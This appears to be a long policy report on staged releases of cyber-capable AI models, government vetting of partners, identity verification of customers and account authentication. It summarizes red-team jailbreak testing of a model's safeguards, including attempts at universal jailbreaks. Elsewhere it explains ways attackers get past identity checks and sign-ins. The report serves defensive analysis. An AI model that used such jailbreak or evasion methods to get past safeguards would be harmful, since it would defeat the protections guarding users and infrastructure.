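A stage can end on a set date or when the developer meets a condition. Executive Order 14409 uses a set period for the government's access, with a limit of 30 days. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). These figures look more like the result of bargaining than estimates of how long the tests take.

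The main advantage of a fixed period is that everyone can plan around it. Software suppliers know when their patches must be ready, and customers know when to have staff available to install them. A fixed period also limits the power of whoever controls the release, because a deadline would make it harder to hoard models. Policy writer Dean Ball's May 2026 essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* warns that a regulator able to restrict releases on its own would have a massive incentive to hoard.

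The disadvantage is that the period can end before the work is finished. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Publishing a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, so an attacker with such a model could exploit the flaw within the hour against anyone who has not installed the patch. A stage meant to protect users should last until most of them have installed the patches, but nobody can know that date in advance.

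When a developer sets a condition for release, it ties the release to the reason for the delay. Anthropic did this in April, when it said that offering models like Mythos widely would require safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It didn't say how good the safeguards had to be or who would judge them. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Seven days later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it described as robust enough.

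Anthropic published evidence for this decision. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders seeking a reward had found no universal jailbreak (a method that reliably defeats the safeguards across many requests). An external partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single-message requests for help with an attack. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

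The two June statements may be consistent. Under the first, safeguards needed to be both strong and precise. Those on Fable 5 also blocked many harmless requests, so Anthropic had made them stronger by making them less precise. That seems a reasonable trade-off. But an outsider could not have predicted it from anything Anthropic published in April, and under a stricter condition the British result might have been a reason to wait.

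A condition is more useful if the developer writes it down before the stage begins, makes it measurable and names someone else to judge it. For example, a developer could require that outside testers fail to find a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, and that suppliers have patched every critical flaw found during the stage. It could also say in advance which events would stop the release, such as a leak of a member's credentials.

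Such a condition also needs some hostile testing, which trusted partners rarely provide. The post *Staged release* suggests that a developer could also admit untrusted users, if they are few enough to monitor closely.

Ball proposes that government agencies test how well models can find software flaws. The threshold for restricting a model would be no lower than the capability of the best open-weight model, since there is little point in withholding what anyone can download. The threshold would rise whenever a better open-weight model appeared, so a restriction could also end because open-weight models had caught up.

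Testers would score the model without guardrails, with only the safeguards trained into it, and with all its safeguards. It would be better to report the three scores separately than to average them, because the average could mislead. Suppose one model scores 90, 60 and 3 out of 100 on the three tests, and another, whose safeguards do nothing, scores 51 each time. Both average 51, but the second is much more dangerous to offer to the public, while the first would be more dangerous if someone stole its weights.

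A developer could combine dates and conditions by setting a minimum period for testing, a condition for moving to the next stage, and a date by which it must either release the model or publish its reasons for waiting. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would work somewhat like this, because each 90-day renewal would require a new finding.

### GPT-5.6: two weeks at the government's request

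OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

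The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It covered all three versions, from the flagship Sol to the cheap and fast Luna. Axios also reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

Accounts of the government's role differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first, while OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Telling officials who the partners are is different from asking their permission, though the difference is smaller if the company would remove any partner they disliked.

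OpenAI did not think Sol had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk in its framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete, working exploit by itself. In its announcement, OpenAI gave the remaining uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. But the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch, so the government's request probably mattered more than OpenAI's caution.

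The announcement also says such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and everyone else. OpenAI accepted the process as the fastest way to a broad release.

The next stage depended on more government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran the tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch, which took place on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the decision as a green light from the administration. Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced beforehand what test result would be good enough.

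The preview lasted 13 days. That is very little time for twenty companies to find flaws, write patches and get customers to install them, so the preview served mainly as extra testing time. The government had the model for about six weeks before the public did, counting the earlier month.

### How officials came to influence the list of partners

Officials had some influence over the choice of partners before GPT-5.6. Ball wrote in early May that Anthropic had apparently asked the White House for permission to offer Mythos Preview to more infrastructure providers, and that the White House had refused. He found no formal process or particular legal authority behind the refusal. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it said it had worked closely with the government and others for several weeks. A week later it promised to widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government".

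In July this influence reportedly became more systematic. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could have the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). That week the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies would find and fix software flaws. One source said Gold Eagle would also let the White House decide who received new models, and that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. The future of company programmes such as Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, was uncertain.

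The White House denies having such a role. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide on timing and scope. The official said the testing and meetings were voluntary and pointed to the executive order, which rules out compulsory licensing.

The denial is accurate about the order but hard to reconcile with how companies behaved. Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market. After that, a company has a strong reason to agree to even a polite request. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* similarly argues that a scheme in which the government helps choose trusted partners tends to move towards being mandatory because of the incentives it creates.

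However, CNBC's strongest claims rest on anonymous sources, and Anthropic's later arrangements suggest a narrower role for officials, limited to helping decide on the most sensitive customers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company has since October reviewed every application for its highest access tier with the government. That tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. The page mentions no government review for the two lower tiers, which also include Mythos models.

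### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the executive order's deadline of 1 August. The White House did not publish the text and would not say when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

More than ten AI companies attended the meeting on 4 August. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that the national cyber director and the Treasury and commerce secretaries led the work together, with no single agency in charge. Afterwards, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it is unclear how final the text was.

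The framework also covers only closed models. Two people at the meeting said the administration would not test open-weight models for the time being. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption and described the exempt models as "lower-cost". If the exemption applies to a very capable model, its developer has an incentive to avoid the review by publishing the weights, which is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

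#### Incumbents and political allies

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that they argue secrecy entrenches the largest developers. These companies had seen the rules in advance, while officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. A start-up that does not know what the government will test can't prepare for the tests or tell investors when it will be able to sell its model. The exemption for open-weight models makes this less serious for some start-ups, but only if they know that it exists and what it covers.

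Secrecy could also hide political favouritism. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects its Democratic counterpart. In the other, it holds up one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which the president's family has invested. The think tank gives no actual example of either, but argues that outsiders would have no way to find out, and cites the administration's legal fight with Anthropic as a reason for suspicion.

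Ball argues that officials who help choose the partners would have a conflict of interest under any president, because governments keep some software flaws secret to use for spying or cyberattacks. For example, an intelligence agency might rely on a flaw in a Microsoft product. Microsoft might find and repair the flaw if it got a model like Mythos, so officials would have a reason to keep the model from the company best placed to protect the public. Ball would give much of the work to licensed private bodies under public oversight, and discloses an affiliation with a group that has worked on legislation for such bodies.

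#### The security case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep parts of the framework secret. Foreign intelligence services would learn from a published benchmark which attacks the US government considers feasible and how well it can measure them. Developers could also train a model to score just below the threshold without making it any safer. A list of partners would show thieves whose passwords to steal, and a list of rejected applicants might show them who has weaker defences. Anthropic had its own reasons for leaving most Glasswing members unnamed, but naming them would carry the same risk.

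These reasons apply to the test questions, the exact threshold and perhaps the names, but hardly to the deadlines, the kinds of organisation that qualify, the official who decides or the appeals process. An attacker gains little from knowing that a water utility must use hardware security keys to become a partner.

Even the names could eventually be made public. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it published cryptographic hashes of its findings on many unpatched flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but lets anyone check later that they haven't been changed. The government could publish a hash of each partner list and the reasons for it, then release the documents a year later. This wouldn't prevent favouritism, but officials would know that the public would eventually see their choices.

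### A sample calendar

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, wants to give outside testers a month with its model, and forty infrastructure companies two months, before releasing it to the public. It also agrees to give the government the full 30 days. The table shows two ways to run this plan, counting from the day the model is finished.

In the first version, Larkfield does as much as possible in parallel. It asks the government during training whether the order covers the model, and it agrees on and vets the partners during the month of testing. In the second version, it starts each of these steps only when the one before is complete. Both versions assume that the public launch is also the model's first release on the European market. CMS says developers that have signed the EU code must complete their risk assessment two weeks before that release.

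| Step | In parallel | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| Government decides whether the order covers the model | Before day 0 | Days 0–14 |
| Government access, with outside testing at the same time | Days 0–30 | Days 14–44 |
| Larkfield and officials discuss the partner list | During government access | Days 44–54 |
| Larkfield vets the partners | During government access | Days 54–68 |
| Cloud companies set up access | During government access | Days 68–75 |
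| Partners use the model | Days 30–90 | Days 75–135 |
| Larkfield repairs a weak safeguard and tests it again | During the partner stage | Days 135–156 |
| Interval between EU risk assessment and launch | Days 76–90 | Days 156–170 |
| General release | Day 90 | Day 170 |

Two of the figures come from Anthropic's current programme. Anthropic aims to review applications to the middle access tier in two weeks, though high demand is making reviews take longer. Customers who use a cloud provider wait about five more business days for a Mythos model. The 14 days for the government's decision, the 10 for discussing the list and the 21 for the repair are guesses.

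The slower plan takes 80 days longer, although the government has the model for 30 days in both. The order's limit applies only to that access, not to the time officials take to decide whether the model is covered or to discuss who should be a partner. If Larkfield chose not to involve the government in the slower plan, it would save the 24 days spent on those two steps, but not the 30 days of access, because the outside testers need that month anyway.

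Finding a problem late also delays the release. If Larkfield finds the weak safeguard in the second week of the partner stage, it can repair the safeguard while the partners keep working. If it finds the problem at the end, everyone has to wait for the repair, and then for two more weeks if the European assessment has to cover the new safeguard.

Other developers keep working during a staged release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, 101 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and eight days after GPT-5.6 became public. CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, but this refers to general performance and may not apply to finding software flaws. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, called it "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules. If Larkfield's lead is also about 100 days, the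 slower plan uses all of it before the public gets the model.

For security, the partners' start date matters more. In the slower plan they get the model on day 75 instead of day 30, so infrastructure companies go another 45 days without using it to find and repair flaws. The other 35 days of delay come after the partner stage begins, and defenders can use them for patching if Larkfield keeps the partners' access on.

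## Checking who a customer is

Before a developer such as Larkfield gives a company early access to a model, it has to confirm that the company is what it claims to be and that the person applying is real and authorized to act for the company. AI developers now do this with much the same know-your-customer checks that banks use.

### Checking a person

Most applicants prove their identity with a phone. They photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and software examines the image for signs of forgery. Because a genuine document could be stolen, they then take a selfie, which software compares with the portrait on the document. Liveness detection looks for evidence that a living person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photograph, a mask or a recording.

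Once the developer knows the applicant's name and date of birth, it can check them against sanctions lists, such as the US Treasury's list of people and organisations that American companies may not do business with. Someone who has proved their identity can still be on a list. Many people share a name with someone on a list, so a member of staff has to compare other details before refusing anyone.

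### Checking an organisation

A developer relies on records to verify an organisation, because there is no face to match against an identity document. According to its *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask an organisation for its legal name, address, tax or registration number and official business documents, and may check them against government registers.

Those records show only that the organisation exists. Registration numbers are public in many countries, so a fraudster can copy the number of a respectable firm. The developer must also check that the applicant is authorised to act for the organisation. OpenAI can ask for information showing that the applicant is allowed to complete the verification. Anthropic accepts an organisation's application to its cyber programme only from an owner or administrator of the organisation's account. Customers who use Anthropic's models through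 a cloud company must run a command in their cloud account to show that they administer it. Administering the account is usually good evidence of authority, although a dishonest administrator would pass the check.

The developer may also want to know who owns the organisation, because a sanctioned person can set up a company that is not itself on a sanctions list. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists owners among the details it asks for, though OpenAI's "compliance or risk screening" may cover them.

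Finally, the applicant states what the organisation does and what it wants the model for. The developer can compare this with the organisation's website, certificates and past work. A stated purpose is harder to verify than a registration number, but it lets the developer question requests that don't fit the business, such as a payroll company asking for help writing exploits.

### What stronger proof adds

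NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set three identity assurance levels (IALs) for checking who a person is. No law requires AI developers to follow the guidelines, but they give a useful scale for comparing checks. They grade identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. A student or employee card with a photograph can count as fair. Superior evidence carries the issuer's digital signature, as the chip in a modern passport does. If the checker doesn't verify that signature, the passport counts only as strong.

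| Level | Evidence | Linking the evidence to the applicant | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | For example, a code sent to a validated address; a face match is optional | Remote or on site |
| IAL2 | One superior piece, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | A face match by software or a person, a sign-in to a digital account or credential, or in some cases a posted code | Remote or on site |
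| IAL3 | As for IAL2 | A comparison with the strongest piece; the checker also keeps a biometric sample, such as a face image | On site, with an agent in the room or on a supervised video kiosk |

Suppose a thief has photographs of a victim's driving licence and control of the victim's phone number. This could be enough to pass at IAL1 if the checker accepts a code sent to that number. At IAL2 the thief would need more evidence and, in a remote check, would have to prove ownership of every piece, but could still try a fake video. At IAL3 the thief has to appear in person, and NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* tells the agent to look for putty or glue on the applicant. The stored biometric sample lets the checker confirm later that the same person is returning.

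All three levels also require the checker to notify the applicant at a validated address, preferably by post at the two higher levels. If someone has used a stolen identity, the notice may be the victim's first warning.

The basic remote check, a photographed passport and a selfie, falls between IAL1 and IAL2. Matching the selfie to the passport is more than IAL1 requires, but one strong document is not enough for IAL2. The vendor would also have to read the passport's chip or get a second piece of evidence, such as a verified phone account. IAL3 would be impractical for thousands of customers around the world, but it might suit the users of Anthropic's highest cyber tier, which is limited to 25 people per organisation.

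### What developers ask for now

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025. It consisted mainly of checking one person's government-issued ID. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and verified organisations got access to advanced models. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

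In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called OpenAI's check a "baby step" and pointed out that it verified organisations and not their individual users. By August 2026 OpenAI had separate checks for businesses and individuals and could ask for either or both, depending on the product.

OpenAI runs more checks on individuals who apply to its cyber programme. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, all run through the identity company Persona. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and admits individuals only to its lower tier, Blue. They must be at least 18 and secure their accounts with a hardware key before the identity check begins.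 Passing does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The Red tier is for organisations and requires stronger verification, which OpenAI does not describe in detail.

Anthropic began its own identity checks in April 2026, also using Persona. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* explains that only select users had to provide ID, for a few uses that Anthropic had not specified. The opening of TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* wrongly implies that every user would need a passport or driving licence. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals provide a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also provides its name,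 address and registration number.

Anthropic's cyber programme also requires proof of professional work. Applicants for the lowest of its three tiers, Defense Access, must pass the identity or business check, describe their security work and attest to some security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier, Red Team Access, is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and Anthropic wants evidence that it can check independently.

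The hospital testers from the first section would probably apply for this tier. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw, among other proofs. A firm without one needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
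- a client reference, or a redacted contract or test report, from the past 12 months

A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough proof. The firm must also attest that it runs background checks on its staff. Anthropic checks the identity of the person who applies, then lets the firm add up to 75 users from the team named in the application. A forger might therefore find it easier to get a job at a verified firm than to pass Anthropic's check.

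Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which gives governments, infrastructure operators and large technology platforms early access to Gemini models for cyber defence. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that the program had more than 650 partners at its launch in September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks that cover an organisation's security history and its record of ethical operations. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Partners may give access only to internal security teams, and must track which employees use it. Google publishes much less than Anthropic about the evidence it accepts, so a small firm can't easily tell whether it would qualify.

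### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

These checks are company policy. The most detailed model for a legal duty to check customers is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 for cloud computing companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can catch up.

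Each provider would have to write a customer identification programme and collect at least the following from every prospective customer:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account

The provider would then work out which customers were foreign and verify their identities. It would do the same for foreign beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise substantial control over a customer or own at least 25% of it. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

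Providers could choose their own methods as long as these gave them a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. They would have to decide in advance what to do when a check failed, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely. They would also need a way to correct the mistake when a legitimate customer failed the check or a criminal opened an account in someone else's name.

The provider would have to record the evidence the customer gave, how it checked that evidence and how it resolved any discrepancy. It would keep these records for two years after the account closed or was last accessed. Every year it would review its programme in light of new threats, certify to the department that the programme complied with the rule, and disclose how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. Violations could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

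The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider, or a type of account or customer, after consulting defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials. A provider could qualify, for example, by already following good security practices to deter abuse. This seems sensible, since a provider that quickly spots an attack from its servers may prevent more harm than one that only checks identity documents.

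The proposal would require providers to verify only foreign customers, so a foreign hacker who convincingly posed as an American would avoid the main check. The department was aware of this gap and asked whether the basic details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

Industry objected to much of the proposal. i2Coalition (2024), a group of internet companies, called its scope too broad and found little evidence in the record that it would work. Others warned that AI developers acting in good faith would move to foreign cloud companies to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The department responded to earlier complaints about cost by letting each provider fit its programme to its size and risks.

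Akin Gump, a law firm, expected a final rule, but the Department of Commerce does not appear to have issued one. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists the text as proposed and not enacted. The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the legal basis for that requirement. The main identity checks rest on an order from January 2021.

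The US government has since made customer checks part of its licensing of AI chip exports. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the government applying these checks to particular countries and deals. One condition for sending certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register (2026), is that the recipient screens its remote users with "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures.

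Even if the department revived the proposed 2024 rule, the rule would probably not cover customers who only send requests to a hosted model, because it defines the service as one on which customers can run software they choose. Congress or the department would need to write new provisions for frontier models, but could reuse most of the proposal: a minimum set of customer details, checks on owners as well as companies, a way to correct mistakes, and a yearly count of failed checks.

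### An illustration: 100,000 applicants

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access to a model, and 200 of them are malicious. The developer's checks stop 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate ones. These figures are invented, and no developer appears to have published its own error rates.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |
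| Refused | 180 | 2,994 | 3,174 |
| Admitted | 20 | 96,806 | 96,826 |

The checks cut the share of malicious users from one in 500 to about one in 4,800, but they also refuse about 17 honest people for every attacker they stop. If the developer knows nothing else about an applicant who fails, there is a 94% chance that the applicant is honest, so a failed check alone is poor grounds for an accusation.

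Stricter checks may do more harm than good. Suppose the developer could stop 95% of the malicious applicants by refusing 6% of the honest ones. It would admit 10 attackers instead of 20, but refuse 5,988 honest people instead of 2,994. That is about 300 more honest people refused for each extra attacker stopped. This might be worth it for a model that could help disable a power grid, but hardly for one that reviews code.

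These figures hold only if everyone applies once. If attackers can keep trying, with an independent 10% chance each time, 41% of them will get in within five attempts, or about 82 of the 200. Anthropic lets rejected cyber applicants reapply after seven days, so five attempts would take about four weeks. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because reviewers can see that the same person has come back. An attacker can avoid this by using a new identity each time, so it helps that OpenAI now lets an individual verify only one account or organisation.

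Second attempts help honest people more, provided they failed the first by accident. If all 2,994 had taken blurry photographs and 3% of them failed again, only about 90 would still be locked out. But someone without an accepted document will fail every time.

### Forged documents

Some early commenters on the department's cloud rule predicted that it would be ineffective because skilled hackers know how to get around identity checks. Software can now produce a convincing picture of a passport and a matching moving face. OpenAI and Anthropic accept only original, physical documents, not scans or screenshots. This makes forgery harder, but the checking software still receives only an image.

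Verifying the issuer's digital signature would be a better defence, because a forger can copy a passport's appearance but can't sign its data as the issuing government. Yet both companies refuse mobile driving licences and other digital IDs. This is reasonable if the vendor only looks at pictures, because a picture of a phone screen proves very little. But NIST treats some digital credentials as superior evidence, because the checker verifies a signature and the holder unlocks the credential on their own device. Developers could accept these credentials and still reject screenshots.

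For video sessions, NIST also requires defences against manipulated media and against injection, in which an attacker replaces the camera feed with a prepared video. None of these measures stops a person from passing the check with their own passport and then handing the account to someone else.

### Front companies

A front company can have a genuine registration and a director with a real passport while its owners are somewhere else. The usual remedy is to trace who owns the company. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that American chip exporters already have to find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is based. An AI developer could ask for the same information.

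A numerical ownership threshold is easy to avoid, since five owners with 20% each would all fall below the 25% line in the Commerce proposal. The proposal therefore also covers anyone with "substantial control", though an outsider may struggle to find out who that is.

Evidence of real work is harder to fabricate. Someone can register a company in a day, but it takes longer to get two certified testers and a satisfied client. According to an October 2026 version of its programme page, Anthropic also considers who the work is ultimately for, whether the organisation might pass the capability on, and whether the organisation's government could compel it to give up access. An intelligence service could still buy an established security firm, but that costs more than registering one and leaves more people who might reveal the scheme. The one-year rule also excludes honest start-ups, such as a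 firm of excellent testers founded six months ago.

### People without accepted papers

Document checks exclude some people before anyone has judged whether they are dangerous. These people may have an expired passport, come from a country that issues only digital identity cards, or live somewhere the developer does not serve. OpenAI, for example, may block accounts that use its API from outside its supported countries.

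Some customers are rejected even though they have the right documents. *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a rejection after the user had completed every step, with no chance to retry. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another user reports that their approved account worked until 18 August. The next day they saw a message that OpenAI could not verify their identity or that their account was ineligible. Individual complaints don't show how common such failures are, but OpenAI has acknowledged a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and told people to apply again, without promising to restore their access.

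OpenAI's staff cannot manually override a verification result or give details about a particular decision. The first rule may stop fraudsters from talking support staff into letting them through, and the second keeps them from learning which check they failed. But the rules also leave an honest person who fails with little way to fix the problem. Anthropic lets people contact its staff once they have used up their attempts, which seems better as long as the staff ask for new evidence and do not simply accept a plausible explanation.

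NIST recommends that checkers offer more than one route to IAL2. If the software fails, for instance, a person can compare the applicant's face with the document during a video call. In some cases the checker can post a code to an address that it has confirmed with an authoritative source. This is slow and a family member could intercept the letter, but it makes large-scale fraud harder. In the illustration, suppose a second review clears 80% of the honest people refused and mistakenly clears 10% of the attackers. Then 599 honest people would remain locked out, while the number of attackers admitted would rise from 20 to 38. The developer would have to decide whether, for the model in question, admitting more honest people justified admitting 18 more attackers.

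The harm from failing a check also depends on what access people lose. At both companies, someone who fails normally keeps the access they already had. A security researcher without a valid passport can still use the public models, although safeguards may block some of their work.

### Stored identity data

A database of passports and faces attracts thieves, and people can't change their faces after a leak. Governments may want the data too. Anthropic keeps the documents and selfies on Persona's systems rather than copying them to its own, but its staff can view them there, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data and shares it beyond its fraud prevention partners only when legal process requires it. These limits reduce misuse, but the images can still be stolen or legally demanded while they are stored.

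Anthropic's age checks are more private. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the verification company Yoti deletes the selfie and document images as soon as it has checked the user's age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or fail. That is enough for an age check because the developer needs to know only one fact about the user. For a dangerous cyber capability, the developer may later need to know who held the account, and a pass or fail doesn't identify them.

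A developer can keep less than it collects. The minimum record in the Commerce proposal describes the evidence and the checks, and need not include an image of the passport. A developer could keep the name, document type, result and date, and have the vendor delete the pictures after the appeal period ends. To stop people from reusing an ID, it could also store the document number scrambled with a secret key. IAL3 allows less deletion because the checker must keep a biometric sample, which is another reason to reserve it for the few users with the most dangerous access.

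### Identity and intent

An identity check at the time of application can't reveal whether someone with a genuine passport is dishonest. It also can't reveal whether someone who applies in good faith might later take a bribe, want revenge after losing their job, or give in to threats.

In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF doubts that customer identification would stop Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that stayed hidden for a long time by using valid accounts. ITIF adds that the paperwork could draw staff away from finding actual attacks. Litan likewise argues that criminals can hijack a verified user's credentials, and that companies need to look for abnormal behaviour. These are good arguments against relying on identity checks alone, but weaker arguments against having any, because less capable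 attackers may not be able to get a valid account another way.

Some of the developers' questions concern intent, at least indirectly. Anthropic requires in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Google checks whether organisations have behaved unethically in the past. But that check can't identify first-time offenders, and applicants can lie about what their project is for.

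The developer might never have checked the identity of an analyst at the hospital testing firm, because the firm's director submitted the passport. If that analyst began to attack hospitals, the developer could detect it only from the account's activity.

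## Authenticating accounts and protecting credentials

Someone who takes over a verified account gets its access without passing an identity check, and the developer's records then attribute the intruder's activity to the verified user.

Account theft could let in more attackers than errors in the identity checks do. In the previous section's illustration, 20 attackers got through among 96,826 approved users. If thieves took over one in 1,000 of the honest accounts in a year, a rate invented for this example, they would control another 97 accounts. A verified account is a more attractive target than an ordinary one because it has fewer restrictions. OpenAI announced stricter sign-in rules for its verified cyber defenders in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026).

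### What each sign-in method stops

A password works for anyone who knows it. Attackers can guess it, find it in another site's leaked database, or trick the user into typing it on a fake page (phishing). NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* makes guessing harder by requiring at least 15 characters when the password is the only protection and allowing no more than 100 failed attempts in a row. Neither rule protects against phishing.

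A one-time code from an app or text message stops a thief who has only the password. But if a user follows a link to a convincing copy of the developer's sign-in page and enters both the password and the code, the attacker's server can pass them to the real site within seconds, letting the attacker sign in. NIST therefore does not count manually entered codes as phishing-resistant.

Codes sent by text are also vulnerable to SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets the victim's phone number moved to a new SIM card and receives the codes. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) criticizes email recovery for a similar weakness, since anyone who controls the inbox can take over the accounts that depend on it.

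A passkey replaces the typed secret with a cryptographic key. A synced passkey is stored in a cloud service, which copies it to the user's other devices. A passkey on a hardware security key never leaves that key. Both kinds protect against fake login pages, but a thief who breaks into the cloud account may be able to copy a synced passkey remotely. To use a hardware key, the thief needs the key itself and often its PIN.

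| Sign-in method | What it stops | What it leaves open | Highest NIST level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Guessing, if it is long and the site limits attempts | Phishing, leaks and reuse on other sites | AAL1 |
| Password and one-time code | Use of a stolen password alone | A fake page that relays the code; SIM swaps, for codes sent by text | AAL2 |
| Synced passkey | Fake pages | Takeover of the cloud account that stores it | AAL2 |
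| Hardware key with a PIN | Fake pages and remote copying | Theft of both key and PIN; malware on a computer where the user is already signed in | AAL3 |

The last column refers to the three levels in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, which are separate from the identity levels in the previous section. AAL1 accepts a single factor, such as a password. AAL2 requires two different factors, for instance something the user knows and something they hold. The site must also offer at least one phishing-resistant method. AAL3 requires a phishing-resistant method and a key that cannot leave its hardware, which rules out synced passkeys.

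The levels also limit how long a user can stay signed in. NIST recommends a maximum of 30 days at AAL1, 24 hours at AAL2 and 12 hours at AAL3, where the site should also sign the user out after 15 minutes of inactivity. These limits matter because malware can steal the small file that keeps a browser signed in, and the thief can then use the account without a password or key until the session ends.

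### How a passkey works

When a user registers a hardware key with a site, the device creates two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps one, the private key, and gives the site the other, the public key. The private key can sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Each sign-in then has four steps:

1. The site sends a challenge, a random number that it has not used before. NIST requires at least 64 bits, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values.
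2. The browser passes the challenge to the hardware key, along with the domain name of the site it is connected to.
3. The hardware key looks for a private key that it created for that domain, and the user touches the device or enters a PIN to approve the sign-in.
4. The hardware key signs the challenge, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

On the fake page, the browser passes the fake domain to the hardware key, which has no private key for it, so the attacker gets nothing even if the page has fooled the analyst. Recording an old sign-in doesn't help the attacker, because the next challenge will be different. Stealing the site's database doesn't help either, because it holds only public keys. By contrast, a site that checks codes from an app has to store the same secret as the app.

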